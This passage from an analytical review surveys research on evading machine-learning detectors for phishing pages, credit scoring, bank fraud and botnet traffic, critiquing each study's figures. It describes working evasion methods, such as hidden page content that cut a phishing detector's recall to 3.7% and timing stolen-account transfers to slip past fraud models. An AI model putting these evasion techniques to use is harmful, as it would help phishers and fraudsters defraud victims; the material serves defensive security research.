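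In-model changes defeated most of the detectors that used all the features. The exceptions relied little on the features that were changed. On Zenodo, the forest and the neural network resisted changes to page features, and on δPhish, the forest resisted changes to URL features. When detectors used only page features on δPhish, every row altered by in-model changes evaded detection, while real edits to the page were much less effective.

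Apruzzese and colleagues argue that their framework "validates" earlier studies that changed rows directly, because an attacker with write access to the detector could make the same changes. The argument is logically sound but of limited practical use, because an attacker with that much control could often replace the verdict itself instead of fooling the model.

The paper's preprocessing attacks provide a better defence of row-level tests. The researchers predicted how an edit to the page would affect other features and changed those too. With the forest on δPhish, these changes had about the same effect as informed edits to the real page. In other cases the predictions were wrong, so tests on rows can replace tests on pages only if the researcher predicts the side effects correctly.

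Most phishers could make the simple edits, which take about a dozen lines of code and no queries. By contrast, Bin Liang and colleagues (2016) needed more than 24 hours of constant queries to defeat Google's phishing page filter, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, who add that retraining a model can undo this kind of work.

### A stronger invisible edit

The modest losses in *SpacePhish* depended heavily on which edits the attacker made. *Multi-SpacePhish* (Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti, 2022) adds 24 new ways to change a page, of which eleven are invisible to the visitor, nine are hard to notice and four are obvious. The attacker still has no access to the detector and makes no queries.

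The most effective invisible edit adds a large amount of hidden content. On δPhish, it cut recall from 94.5% to 3.7% for the forest that uses all the features, and from 94.7% to zero for the forest that uses only page features. Both results are lower than any that Constrained Adaptive Attack achieved on a different set of phishing URLs, even with full knowledge of its target networks.

Edits that visitors would easily notice did the least damage. The strongest of them changes the colour of the text, and on δPhish it affected only logistic regression with all the features, which lost 12 percentage points. The most effective hard-to-notice edit, adding small images at the bottom of the page, cut the recall of page-only logistic regression from 78% to 47%. These detectors therefore mostly measure things that visitors don't notice, so a phisher can evade them without making the page less convincing.

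Yuan and colleagues don't test why hidden content works so well. A likely reason is that the program that extracts the features ignores whether an element is visible, so hidden content can change the counts and ratios for the whole page. A detector that measured only visible content should resist this edit, but it would have to render every page first.

These figures are for the most effective of the 11 invisible edits. A phisher who didn't know which edit that was could have picked a weaker one, but the paper now identifies it.

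The new results also contradict the first paper's ranking, in which attacks become more effective as the attacker gains access. Two further attacks on δPhish assume write access. Deleting the page's forms during preprocessing lowered detectors' recall by 1 to 8 percentage points, and swapping characters for lookalikes inside the model lowered page-only detectors' recall by 10 to 17. Both were far less effective than the hidden content. The journal version of *Multi-SpacePhish* reports that combining page edits with direct changes to the row can reduce detection from 95% to zero. Hidden content alone already reduced it to 3.7%, so write access added little in that case.

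The paper's edits to URLs are less convincing. One of the six edits inserts a space into the domain, which a working hostname cannot contain. Others add, delete or swap letters in the domain, so the phisher would have to register a new domain. Changes to the path are realistic, because the phisher chooses what comes after the domain. These path changes lowered the recall of URL-only detectors on δPhish, but did not lower the recall of the URL-only neural network on Zenodo.

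#### Detectors built by someone else

Yuan and colleagues also tested their edits on eight detectors from MLSEC, a yearly evasion competition run by security companies. These detectors take only a page's code as input and return the probability that it is phishing. The test set had ten pages.

The original edit, 50 invisible links, lowered the scores by 3.4% on average. The figures below show the average scores for the stronger invisible edit and the image edit.

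| Detectors | Original pages | Hidden content | Added images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.87–0.88 | 0.51–0.52 | 0.87 |
| 5 and 7 | 0.82–0.83 | 0.83–0.84 | 0.64 |
| 6 and 8 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.82–0.83 | 0.85 |

Hidden content almost completely fooled two detectors and had no useful effect on four others. The scores match in pairs, so the eight detectors may have only about four distinct designs. A phisher usually doesn't know which detector protects a particular victim, and no single edit in this table would reliably fool all of them. But an edit that fools only some detectors can still be profitable when the phisher targets thousands of people.

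### Language models and visual comparison

Some newer detectors don't use hand-picked features. A language model can take the text of an address or a page as input and learn which patterns matter. This removes fixed thresholds, such as the one at 53 characters, but the phisher still writes the whole address. The 2020 survey describes an early example, in which Bahnsen and colleagues (2018) attacked a neural network that processes addresses one character at a time. They built new addresses out of ones that had worked in past attacks.

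*PhishLang* (2024) applies MobileBERT, a small language model, to a page's source code. Its robustness tests use edits that change the code but preserve the layout, like those that defeated the forests in *Multi-SpacePhish*. *PhishLang* runs entirely on the user's device, so an attacker can query a copy without limit, as Liang and colleagues did with Google's filter.

Visual detectors rely on a phishing page's resemblance to a known brand, which a phisher can't easily give up. They compare a logo or a whole screenshot with stored images of real brands and check whether the address belongs to the matching brand. Hidden code doesn't alter a screenshot, so the strongest edit in *Multi-SpacePhish* should have little effect on these detectors. But the phisher also supplies the images, and *PhishLang* cites work by Thomas Panum and colleagues showing that small pixel changes can fool image-based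 detectors.

Both approaches need access to the page. Many phishing sites use cloaking, showing the phishing page to likely victims and something harmless, or an error, to automated scanners. *PhishLumos* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2025) measured how cloaking affects a detector based on a large language model and two visual detectors. It tested them on 1,000 legitimate addresses and on phishing campaigns confirmed by analysts at JPCERT/CC, Japan's computer emergency response team.

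| Detector | Main evidence | Recall, page visible (18 campaigns) | Recall, page hidden (85 campaigns) | False alarms per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatPhishDetector | Page content, given to a language model | 100% | 34.1% | 11 |
| Phishpedia | Logo | 83.3% | 1.2% | 2 |
| VisualPhishNet | Overall appearance | 66.7% | 0% | 347 |
| PhishLumos | Shared infrastructure | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The language-model detector caught every campaign when scanners could see the page but missed about two-thirds when they couldn't. The visual detectors missed nearly everything in the second case. A more capable model wouldn't solve this, because an error page contains no logo or login form to recognise. These detectors may resist edits to a page better than classifiers that use feature tables, but a phisher can avoid their checks by cloaking the page.

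The samples are small. The percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 18 and 85, so the test apparently used one address per campaign. Chiba and colleagues claim that PhishLumos beat every rival with p < 0.001 in both settings, but that can't be right for Phishpedia on visible pages. PhishLumos and Phishpedia made six errors in total there, so they disagreed on at most six cases, which is too few for such a low p-value. The gap on hidden pages is large enough that the choice of significance test doesn't matter.

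Scanners failed to get the phishing content for 77% of the addresses in the study. The share of campaigns with this problem rose from 48.7% in 2023 to 95.4% in 2024 and 100% in early 2025. Cloaking may not explain every failure, because the figures include pages that returned a "not found" error, some of which hosting companies may already have removed.

### Detection from shared infrastructure

A phisher who hides a page still has to host it, and running hundreds of sites is cheaper if the sites share servers and software. PhishLumos starts with one suspicious address and uses these connections to search for the rest of the campaign.

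A group of programs built on the language model GPT-4.1 carries out the search. They first retrieve old scans of the address. If they find an error or a redirect to an unrelated well-known site, they check further but don't treat it as proof. They then look up which servers the domain has used, which other domains have used those servers, and which sites share its certificates. They use this evidence to draft seven to ten possible rules, run each as a search of past web scans, inspect a sample of the results and keep the best rules. A rule might cover every address that matches a certain pattern and redirects to one bank's official site within a certain period.

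The system can also move to a broader clue when a narrow one stops working. In one case, the phishers kept switching servers but stayed with the same network operator. A rule that combined the operator's network with a domain pattern found 4,118 more addresses.

The test data contained 103 campaigns with 6,020 addresses. PhishLumos's rules covered 100% of the known addresses in the median campaign and 93% on average. Median coverage fell to 2.2% when the system drafted a single rule without checking it, instead of comparing several. Processing each starting address took about a minute and cost about 25 cents.

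Chiba and colleagues don't explain how they sorted the addresses into campaigns. If they used shared servers or address patterns, rules based on the same clues would naturally have high coverage.

The claim about PhishLumos's speed is also weaker than it looks. The paper reports that the system identified campaigns a median of eight days before analysts confirmed them. But it used a version of GPT-4.1 from April 2025, and the confirmed campaigns end in March 2025, so it must have analysed them afterwards. The eight days can only be an estimate of how early a rule could have worked, and the rules may have benefited from evidence that appeared only later.

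In a later six-month field study, PhishLumos produced rules for 322 of 600 difficult starting addresses, or 53.7%, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New anti-phishing system finds scam networks by mapping domains, IPs, and certificates*. The rest didn't share enough infrastructure with other sites, as Help Net Security's *PhishLumos* explains. A phisher can therefore defeat the method by using new servers and domains for each site, or by hiding pages on hacked sites with good reputations. Using new infrastructure every time makes large campaigns more expensive.

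The 322 rules found 192,407 more addresses, about 600 per rule. At least one engine in a service that combines many security scanners later flagged 92% of them as malicious. A single flag is weak evidence, however. The service used 90 engines in the earlier test. If each one wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate sites, and their errors were independent, about 60% of legitimate sites would have at least one flag. The true figure would be lower because real engines often make the same mistakes.

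False alarms matter more for a rule than for a single verdict, because one bad rule can block hundreds of sites. PhishLumos flagged one of the 1,000 legitimate addresses, and its rules matched none of the top-ranking websites in a separate check. Both tests are weighted towards well-known sites. A small business on the same cheap hosting as a phishing campaign is at greater risk of being wrongly blocked, and neither test measures that risk well.

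Chiba and colleagues intend PhishLumos for analysts investigating a few important cases, while mail filters and web proxies apply the finished rules to ordinary traffic. The rules have already had to change as attackers changed their methods. The Brighter Side of News reports that by early 2025 the rules relied less on server addresses and page content and more on patterns in the original URL. Phishers can easily change those patterns, although those who rent a kit may have to wait for its developer to do it.

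## How do credit-scoring and bank fraud models fare?

The results of an attack on a credit-scoring model depend heavily on which features the researchers let the attacker change. Unlike a phisher, who writes the entire URL, a borrower supplies only part of a credit file. Credit bureaus and the lender's own systems supply the rest, and the lender can check some of what the borrower declares.

### Declared and recorded fields

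The columns of a Lending Club loan come from several places.

| Source | Examples | How an applicant could change them |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's statements | Income, purpose of the loan, housing | Type something else |
| The applicant's request | Amount, term | Ask for a different loan |
| Credit bureaus | Card balances, open accounts, bankruptcies | Pay off debt, open or close accounts, wait |
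| The lender | Interest rate, grade | Not directly |
| Calculation | Instalment, ratio of debt to income | Change the figures that go into it |

Zeng and colleagues make a similar distinction when they treat credit bureau records as fixed. Fields that applicants declare themselves are harder to falsify when the lender checks them. Lending Club's data include a column for whether the company verified the applicant's income, and declaring a false income is much riskier when the lender asks for payslips.

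In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) let their attacks change only six fields: income, debt-to-income ratio, card balance, the share of the card limit in use, purpose and zip code. Gradient-based attacks on three models cut AUC from about 0.90 to between 0.86 and 0.88. In a preliminary test, an attack with the same budget that could change any column cut AUC to 0.74, so most of that drop came from columns that applicants can't edit.

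AUC is a poor measure of evasion here. Setting random fields to their highest or lowest values lowered AUC about as much as the targeted attacks did, but it made the models flag more applicants as likely defaulters. One targeted attack reduced the number of applicants that logistic regression flagged from 17,232 to 15,947, a 7% drop.

Even this modest effect may be an overestimate. Card balances come from a credit bureau, so a borrower can lower one by paying it off but can't type in a new figure. The attacks also change income and the debt-to-income ratio separately, although the ratio depends on income. For an applicant with debt payments of $1,000 a month, raising income from $60,000 to $72,000 a year must lower the ratio from 20% to 16.7%. The budget is also generous, allowing each feature to change by up to a tenth of its range. Incomes in the raw data go up to $8.7 million, so unless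 the researchers' outlier filter removed the richest applicants, an attack could add about $870,000 to a declared income.

The starting AUC of 0.90 is also suspicious, because Simonetto and colleagues reached only about 0.72 on a larger set of Lending Club loans. A gap that large often means that some column in the data reveals the outcome.

### An overdraft system at a bank

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, attacked a random forest of 500 trees that BGL BNP Paribas in Luxembourg had built for its own use. The bank uses the model when a payment would take a customer's balance below zero. The model either approves the overdraft automatically or recommends that a member of staff reject it. An attack that evades the model therefore also avoids the human check, and the bank finds out only when the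 customer fails to repay.

Each request has 46 features, and a customer can change 16 of them. The bank doesn't disclose what they are. The forest was right on about 80% of 125,000 test requests, and the attacks started from requests it had correctly rejected.

An existing attack designed for decision trees changed the model's decision in 75% of cases, and one designed for neural networks did so in 80%. But when the researchers checked the altered requests against the constraints, none was valid.

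Ghamizi and colleagues then wrote a genetic algorithm, CoEvA2, a forerunner of the MOEVA attack described earlier. It gives each candidate row x a total,

2f₁(x) + f₂(x) + 100f₃(x) + 1,000f₄(x),

and looks for rows with the lowest totals. Here f₁ is the model's estimated probability that the request is one to reject, f₂ is the distance from the original row, f₃ is 1 divided by the overdraft amount, and f₄ is the average violation of the constraints. The third term makes the search prefer larger overdrafts, as a thief would. The researchers chose the weights to match the bank's priorities, so an average violation of 0.001 counts as much as a distance of 1.

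The researchers ran CoEvA2 on 4,000 rejected requests, then again with one of its goals removed. The table gives the share of requests for which the search found at least one suitable row.

| The altered request | All four goals | No distance goal | No amount goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies the constraints | 58.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Gets approval | 27.1% | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Does both | 17.2% | 0% | 18.8% |
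| Does both, for more than 1,000 currency units | 8.45% | 0% | 0% |

The full attack succeeded on 8.45% of requests. Without the distance goal, the search found no valid rows, although the weight on constraints stayed the same. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest that the distance goal keeps the search close to the original, valid row. Removing the amount goal let the search find valid, approved rows for slightly more requests (18.8% instead of 17.2%), but none for an amount large enough to matter to the bank.

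The paper also reports more than 13,000 valid adversarial examples. This figure adds little, because CoEvA2 keeps 40 rows for each request, so the 338 successes would make 13,520.

A customer could not run this attack by making requests. CoEvA2 needs the model's exact probabilities and keeps 40 candidates through 10,000 generations, which took about 24 days for the 4,000 requests. Someone inside the bank with a copy of the model could run it, but success would still depend on the customer's history, because the other 30 features stay fixed.

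#### Retraining the model

Ghamizi and colleagues retrained the forest on 4,000 evasive requests, labelled for rejection. They then ran CoEvA2 on 4,000 new requests and found no valid evasions.

This shows that the retrained model resists the attack it trained on, but a different attack might still work. During the original attack, the amounts rose to the system's maximum within 200 generations and stayed there. The retrained forest may therefore have learned little more than to reject very large overdrafts, which would leave it open to an attacker who asks for less. The researchers don't report how it performed on ordinary requests, so it is unclear whether it also turned away more good customers.

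### Transfers from a stolen account

A thief who takes over someone's bank account can change even fewer fields. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the thief has used malware or phishing to gain control of the account and see a month of its history. The money has to go to an accomplice's account, so the thief mainly chooses the amount and time of each transfer.

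The fraud detector's columns mostly summarise the customer's behaviour, such as the number of payments in the past day or the average amount over 30 days. A thief who calculated an ideal row might find that no transfer could produce it. Carminati and colleagues therefore start from a possible transfer, calculate the resulting row and give it to a substitute model. The thief sends the transfer only if the substitute accepts it.

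There are too many possible times to try them all, but most give the same totals. If the victim made a payment at 9:00, the count for the past hour changes just after 9:00 and again just after 10:00, so the search only needs to try times near such changes.

The researchers used real transactions from a banking group and added synthetic frauds because the data they received contained no frauds. They trained the substitute model on payments from 2012–13 and the detectors on payments from 2014–15. Each detector flagged the 1% of transactions with the highest scores, about as many as the bank's staff could review.

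The table shows results for a thief who knows nothing about the detector. The thief attempts 20 transfers of €2,500 from each of 80 accounts in the first plan, and five transfers of €15,000 from each of 320 accounts in the second. "Evaded" is the average share of sent transfers that the detector missed, and "caught" is the share of victims for whom it flagged at least one transfer.

| Detector | Recall before attack | €2,500: evaded | €2,500: caught | €15,000: evaded | €15,000: caught |
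|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96% | 63% | 93% | 62% | 68% |
| Neural network | 87% | 85% | 44% | 88% | 22% |
| XGBoost | 94% | 80% | 69% | 87% | 26% |
| Logistic regression | 46% | 100% | 0% | 98% | 5% |
| Active learning, which uses analysts' feedback | 90% | 54% | 100% | 84% | 36% |
| Banksealer, in use at the bank | 12% | 95% | 6% | 75% | 26% |

The random forest did best overall but missed more than 60% of the transfers. Under the first plan, it still caught the thief at 93% of victims, because each account had about 12 transfers and one alarm was enough. Repeated inspections raise a botnet operator's risk of being caught in the same way. The second plan used fewer, larger transfers, which gave the detectors fewer chances, and the thief's total takings against the forest rose from about €650,000 to €8.1 million. The increase is partly because the second plan was six times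 as large.

Banksealer already missed 88% of the synthetic frauds before the attack, so its results provide little evidence about evasion. The evasion figures also exclude the transfers that the substitute model rejected, which were about 41% of transfers in the first plan and 30% in the second.

Carminati and colleagues summarise their evasion rates as 60% to 100%, but some are lower. A thief who had the detector's training data evaded the active-learning system only 45% of the time with €2,500 transfers. Partial knowledge of the system generally made little difference. A thief with full knowledge evaded every detector every time, but this is almost true by definition, because a thief with an exact copy of the detector can send only the transfers it accepts.

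*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) cautions that most attacks in this research target static systems, while banks process a continuous stream of payments. Carminati and colleagues trained their detectors on data from October to January and attacked them in February. A bank that retrained its detector on the first confirmed frauds could stop some of the later ones.

### What a human reviewer might notice

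Many fraud systems send suspicious cases to a person. In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues tried to account for this in their attack by penalizing changes more heavily in fields that a reviewer is likely to check.

One study used the German Credit dataset, which has 1,000 loan applications with 20 features, and treated the 300 risky applicants as fraudsters. Its XGBoost model flagged anyone with a score above 0.192. Standard attack software used a threshold of 0.5, so it stopped too early and would count a row that scored 0.40 as a success even though the model still flagged it. Changing the software's threshold to 0.192 raised the success rate of all three attacks from 0% to 100%.

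To represent the reviewer, Cartella and colleagues multiply the change to each feature by a weight before measuring the total distance:

w = αh + β[(1 − h)(1 − v) + hv].

Here h is 1 if a reviewer checks the feature and 0 otherwise, v is the feature's importance to the model, and α and β are chosen constants. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, changing an important feature (v = 0.8) gets a weight of 1.4 if a reviewer checks it and 0.1 if not. Changing an unimportant feature (v = 0.1) gets 1.05 if a reviewer checks it and 0.45 if not. The weights therefore steer the attack toward features that matter to the model and that nobody checks.

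For the Boundary Attack, the weights reduced changes to checked fields from 592 to 214 across the 82 applications, or from about seven to fewer than three per application. The other two attacks improved by only about 16%.

Cartella and colleagues assumed that a reviewer would check ten of the 20 fields, including the purpose and amount of the loan, but no reviewer took part in the experiment. In one of their examples, changing only the status of the applicant's current account lowers the score from 0.275 to 0.127. According to the dataset's codes, an applicant with a small positive balance now claims to have no current account. The researchers describe such changes as highly imperceptible, but the applicant's own bank could disprove this one by checking its records.

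They also tested the method on a fraud detection system in commercial use, which they don't identify. They used a substitute model to design 44 altered frauds, then submitted them to the system. It gave 35 of them a lower score than the original and automatically accepted six, or 13.6%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 27%. That is far below the 100% the researchers achieved on their own model, but the test is still some of the best evidence that such attacks can transfer to a working system.

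### When applicants know the rule

The attacks so far start with a fixed model. A lender could instead expect applicants to adapt and choose a rule that still works after they have done so. Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo and colleagues (2016) analysed this problem in *Strategic Classification* as a game with two stages:

1. The lender publishes a rule f, where f(x) = 1 means approval and f(x) = 0 means refusal.
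2. An applicant whose true record is x presents the record x′ that maximises g·f(x′) − c(x, x′), where g is the value of approval and c is the cost of the change.

The lender wants to use applicants' true records to approve those who would repay and refuse the others. It sees only x′, the record each applicant presents, so it has to predict how applicants will respond to each possible rule.

Suppose a lender looks only at savings. It has 1,000 applicants, with savings spread evenly from $0 to $10,000. Those with at least $5,000 will repay. Approval is worth $200 to each applicant. An applicant can make their savings look larger by borrowing money for a few days, at a cost of 10 cents per dollar. Nobody will pay more than $200, so nobody will add more than $2,000.

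If the lender publishes a threshold of $5,000, everyone with at least $3,000 of their own can reach it, so the lender approves 200 people who won't repay. If it publishes a threshold of $7,000, only those with at least $5,000 can reach it, and the lender makes no mistakes.

The higher threshold costs honest applicants money. The 200 people with savings between $5,000 and $7,000 are good risks, but they now have to inflate those savings to get a loan. They pay $100 each on average, or $20,000 in total, and the lender receives none of it.

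The solution also requires the lender to know what manipulation costs each applicant. If the lender assumes that everyone pays 10 cents per dollar borrowed, it wrongly passes an applicant with only $3,000 who pays 5 cents, because that applicant can add $4,000. It also wrongly fails an applicant with $5,500 who pays 20 cents, because that applicant can add only $1,000.

Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for choosing a nearly optimal rule when the cost is roughly the value of the record presented minus the value of the true one. For arbitrary costs, they proved that finding even an approximately optimal rule is computationally intractable in general.

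### Lying, gaming and improving

An applicant could show the lender $2,000 more in savings in three ways. Forging a bank statement is lying because the record is false. Borrowing the money for a week is gaming because the balance is real but the applicant is no more likely to repay. Saving the money over a year is improvement if the larger reserve makes default less likely.

The three can produce the same row, so a classifier that uses only this row has to treat them alike. The lender needs more information to tell them apart. Checking the statement with the bank would expose the forgery, and the average balance over a year would expose the short loan.

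Borrowers who change their behavior to get a better credit score have improved if the change lowers their risk of default, and have gamed the score if it doesn't. A feature can predict repayment without affecting it. For example, even if people who apply in the morning repay more often, waiting until morning doesn't make a borrower more reliable. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt (2020) argue in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that a lender can't design a rule that rewards improvement without working out which features affect repayment. Data on past loans may not be enough to show this, because people with large savings, for example, differ from other borrowers in many other ways that could also affect repayment.

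#### Does asking for a smaller loan fool the model?

Suppose a credit-scoring model rejects an applicant for a $10,000 loan but approves the same person for $9,000. An attack program would count this as a successful evasion, but the applicant might object that nobody was deceived. The request is honest, the loan and its instalment are smaller, and the lender has less to lose.

This objection is correct for many borrowers. The "default" label in the data records the outcome of the original loan. Nobody observed what would have happened with the smaller one, so approving it was not necessarily an error.

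But a smaller loan doesn't guarantee that the borrower will repay. A fraudster who never intends to repay will default on either amount, and a borrower who later loses a job may be no more able to pay $299 a month than $332. The model may also overestimate how much a smaller loan reduces risk. To measure the actual effect, a lender would have to compare similar borrowers who received loans of different sizes for reasons unrelated to their risk.

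The objection becomes stronger as the change grows. Simonetto and colleagues' tests use a distance budget of 0.5 on rescaled features. Within that budget, given the ranges in Niewzwaag and colleagues' data and the toy loan's rate and term, an attacker who lowered only the amount and instalment could cut the loan by about $15,000. A request for $10,000 is very different from one for $25,000, and approving it could well be correct.

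Benchmark success rates on loans therefore mix real errors with decisions that may be right. Suppose an attack changes 600 of 1,000 refusals to approvals, and 200 of those borrowers would have repaid the altered loan. The benchmark success rate would be 60%, but the model would have been wrong in 40%. No one knows the correct split for LCLD, and few of the studies that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed address whether altered rows keep their true label.

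The objection is much weaker against the bank studies. CoEvA2 makes the overdraft larger, which is unlikely to make it safer. In Carminati and colleagues' experiment, a transfer from a stolen account is theft regardless of its amount or timing.

### A field experiment in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight tested a decision rule designed to account for people changing their behaviour in response to it. The experiment involved more than a thousand people in Kenya, where some lenders use data from applicants' phones to decide on small loans. The researchers built a smartphone app that recorded how participants used their phones, and they paid participants according to that behaviour.

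The researchers first offered participants money to change particular behaviours, such as how many calls or texts they sent. The responses showed how hard each behaviour was to change. People could change outgoing communication more easily than incoming, and texts more easily than calls. Simple measures, such as the average length of a call, were easier to manipulate than complex ones, such as how much the length varied.

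The researchers then used these costs to build decision rules. In a simple version of their model, a rule pays b for each unit of a behaviour, and changing the behaviour by d units costs the person kd²/2. The person's net gain, bd − kd²/2, is largest when d = b/k, so doubling the payment would double the manipulation. If a rule pays 10 shillings per text and k is 2, the person sends five more texts.

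Some people can send extra texts more easily than others, so the rule can't correct for them by subtracting, say, five from everyone's count, and the count becomes a worse guide to what the rule is meant to predict. A robust rule therefore puts less weight on behaviours that some people can change easily, even if those behaviours predict well when nobody has a reason to change them.

In the last stage, participants could earn money if a rule classified them as having a certain trait, such as a high income. Some rules came from ordinary machine learning and others accounted for manipulation. The researchers told some participants how the rule worked. Participants changed their behaviour to earn more, and among those who knew the rule, the rules that accounted for manipulation predicted better than the ordinary ones.

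This study gives much stronger evidence of how people respond than a search program does, because real people decided what was worth changing. But the participants were earning rewards rather than borrowing money, and the rules predicted personal traits, not loan repayment. A lender would also have to repeat the cost estimates as people found easier ways to change their data.

### Telling applicants why

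A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a refused application that would have led to approval, such as "you would have been approved with $2,000 less card debt". Finding one is almost the same mathematical problem as finding an evasion, because both require searching for a small change to the input that gets a better result from the model. Hashemi and Fathi (2020), in *PermuteAttack*, use this connection to explain credit scorecards with methods from research on attacks.

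Researchers use the term recourse for an applicant's ability to turn a refusal into an approval by changing something within their control. The arguments for telling applicants why they were refused concern both fairness and accuracy. Applicants can then correct a mistake in their file, challenge a reason that makes no sense, or pay down the debt that led to the refusal. If the changes they make leave them more likely to repay, the lender gains a good customer. People who don't know the reason may waste time and money changing the wrong thing.

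The argument against explaining credit refusals is that explanations also help applicants who intend to lie. An applicant who is told "Your income is $3,000 too low" knows which figure to falsify and by how much. Several explained refusals could reveal much of the model. Even honest applicants can make a rule less accurate if they follow advice that improves their score without reducing their risk.

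Hiding the reasons for a credit decision gives the lender only limited protection, because a fraud ring can compare the results of many applications. An honest borrower usually sees only one result, so secrecy may hurt that borrower more than the ring. US lenders must give the main reasons for denying credit, but they don't necessarily have to reveal exact thresholds.

The risk of giving an applicant an explanation depends on the feature it mentions. Telling an applicant to reduce card debt is fairly safe, since the lender can check the balance with a credit bureau and paying off debt probably makes repayment easier. Telling an applicant that a higher income would help is safe only if the lender verifies income. Applicants can game recorded fields too, as the trade in credit piggybacking shows. If a lender can't safely reveal that it uses a feature, it has some reason to doubt whether it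 should rely on that feature.

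## How do botnet traffic classifiers fare?

Researchers have evaded most of the botnet detectors they attacked, and when an attack failed, a longer or better-designed search has often succeeded. These evasions worked even though a botnet's operator controls only part of the traffic summaries that detectors use. The operator decides what each infected machine sends, but other machines send the replies, and the infected computer's owner is often using it too.

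### From packets to rows

A flow-based detector reduces each connection to one row. Suppose a bot sends ten packets in nine seconds, then an eleventh packet of 1,500 bytes three seconds later.

| Column | Ten packets | Eleven packets |
|---|---|---|
| Packets sent | 10 | 11 |
| Bytes sent | 5,000 | 6,500 |
| Duration | 9 s | 12 s |
| Average packet size | 500 bytes | 591 bytes |
| Average gap between packets | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
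| Bytes per second | 556 | 542 |

The extra packet changes all six columns. A program that raised only the byte count would create a row that contradicts itself.

Other detectors summarize everything a machine does in a fixed period. *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) builds its version of CTU-13 this way, with each row covering one minute. The columns are grouped by port, with one group for each of 17 common ports and one for all other ports. For packets, bytes and seconds, each group holds the total across connections and the smallest and largest values for a single connection. It also holds counts of connections that use TCP and UDP, the two main protocols for carrying data between programs. If the toy flow is the only connection on its port in that minute, the eleventh packet changes nine columns.

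Kitsune, a detector that several studies attack, computes a row of statistics for every packet. The row describes the size, number and timing of recent packets, with less weight on older ones. Adding a packet therefore also changes the rows for later packets.

### What the operator can change

The bot needs most of its existing traffic to do its job, so attacks usually delay packets or add new ones.

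| Change | Main limits |
|---|---|
| Longer gaps between packets | Connections time out, and the bot works more slowly |
| Padding | A packet holds at most about 1,500 bytes, and the program at the other end must still understand it |
| Extra packets or connections | They use bandwidth and may cause replies that also enter the row |

The operator can't lower the number of connections the bot has already made, or remove traffic from other programs on the machine. The operator could shape traffic in both directions between the bot and its control server, because the operator runs both ends, but when the bot scans strangers' computers for weaknesses, those computers determine the replies.

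Chernikova and Oprea let the attacker change only the 432 of 756 columns that describe sent traffic. This limit is too strict for an operator who also runs the server, and it may be too generous in other cases, because sending more data usually brings back more acknowledgements.

### Attacks on single flows

Apruzzese and Colajanni (2018), in *Evading botnet detectors based on flows and random forest with adversarial samples*, trained a random forest to separate botnet flows from benign ones in a public dataset of real traffic. An attacker could easily evade it with slight, targeted changes to the bots' network activity. Geiginger and Zseby (2024), in *Evading Botnet Detection*, reached a similar result with a random forest and a support vector machine, a model that looks for the widest gap between two classes. Their detectors used only features that remain visible when traffic is encrypted.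 Encryption hides what a bot sends but not how much it sends or when, so encrypting traffic does not remove this weakness.

These results seem to conflict with the 2021 test described earlier, in which the MOEVA attack got only 5.4% of botnet rows past a random forest. The difference may come from what each row contains. A row for a single flow has a handful of columns, and changing one or two can be enough to evade a classifier. The rows in the 2021 test had 756 columns that added up data from many connections.

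Chernikova and Oprea tested both single-connection rows and one-minute rows. For single connections, the attacker could change the packets sent, the bytes sent and the duration. Their attack fooled a small neural network every time at an L2 distance of 2, and random changes of random size succeeded 73% of the time. But this network was a poor detector even before the attack. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.70, compared with 0.97 for their network for one-minute rows.

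### Adding connections with FENCE

FENCE is a white-box attack that follows gradients, as projected gradient descent does, but updates related columns together. On the one-minute rows it works as follows:

1. The program finds the changeable column with the largest gradient and identifies its port.
2. It adds a fixed number of connections on that port.
3. It uses the gradient to choose how many packets these connections send, then sets the bytes and duration to values that fit.
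4. It recalculates the port's totals, minimums and maximums.
5. If the row is now too far from the original, it halves the change and tries again.

The program repeats these steps with other columns until the verdict flips or it runs out of attempts.

Chernikova and Oprea used three captures of one botnet, Neris. They trained the classifier on two and attacked it on the third, where it had detected 397 of 407 botnet rows. FENCE succeeded on 99% of them at a distance of 16. At a distance of 12, the AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.12, so the classifier usually gave a botnet row a lower score than a benign one. At distances above 10, every successful attack needed at most 12 new connections.

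These distances are on a different scale from the 0.5 budget in Simonetto and colleagues' tests. The column counts are consistent with 18 groups of 24 changeable columns each. If every column ran from 0 to 1, changing one whole group could move a row by at most √24, or about 4.9. But FENCE typically changed a single port at distances above 12.

The paper's only detailed example adds 12 connections on port 443, which normally carries encrypted web traffic. The log entry for one of them shows 87 packets of 1,292 bytes each over about seven minutes. If all 12 are alike, they add 1.3 megabytes to disguise one minute of activity. Disguising a whole day at that rate would take about 1.9 gigabytes per machine, which a home connection can carry but a network administrator might notice.

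The example may also be harder to produce than it looks. Its TCP connections receive nothing from the other end, but an ordinary TCP connection can't carry data until the other side has answered, and the answer would change columns that FENCE treats as fixed. Similar one-sided connections appear in the original logs, perhaps because the monitor missed the replies, so the row isn't impossible. An operator who used normal connections would have to allow for the changes to the fixed columns.

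#### Updating columns during the search

Chernikova and Oprea also attacked a classifier that predicts whether the internet domains contacted by a company's computers are malicious. FENCE fooled it 98% of the time at a distance of 20 from the original input. A standard image attack followed by a single repair succeeded on only 2 of 412 domains. On loan data, *FraudBench* found a similar gap between repairing rows during an attack and filtering them afterwards.

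A consistent row can still be impractical for an attacker to produce. For one altered domain, the age since registration rises from 349 to 3,616. If the unit is days, the attacker would have to wait about nine years or obtain an older domain. Chernikova and Oprea acknowledge the cost of this change and note that FENCE can treat the column as fixed.

### Altering real packets

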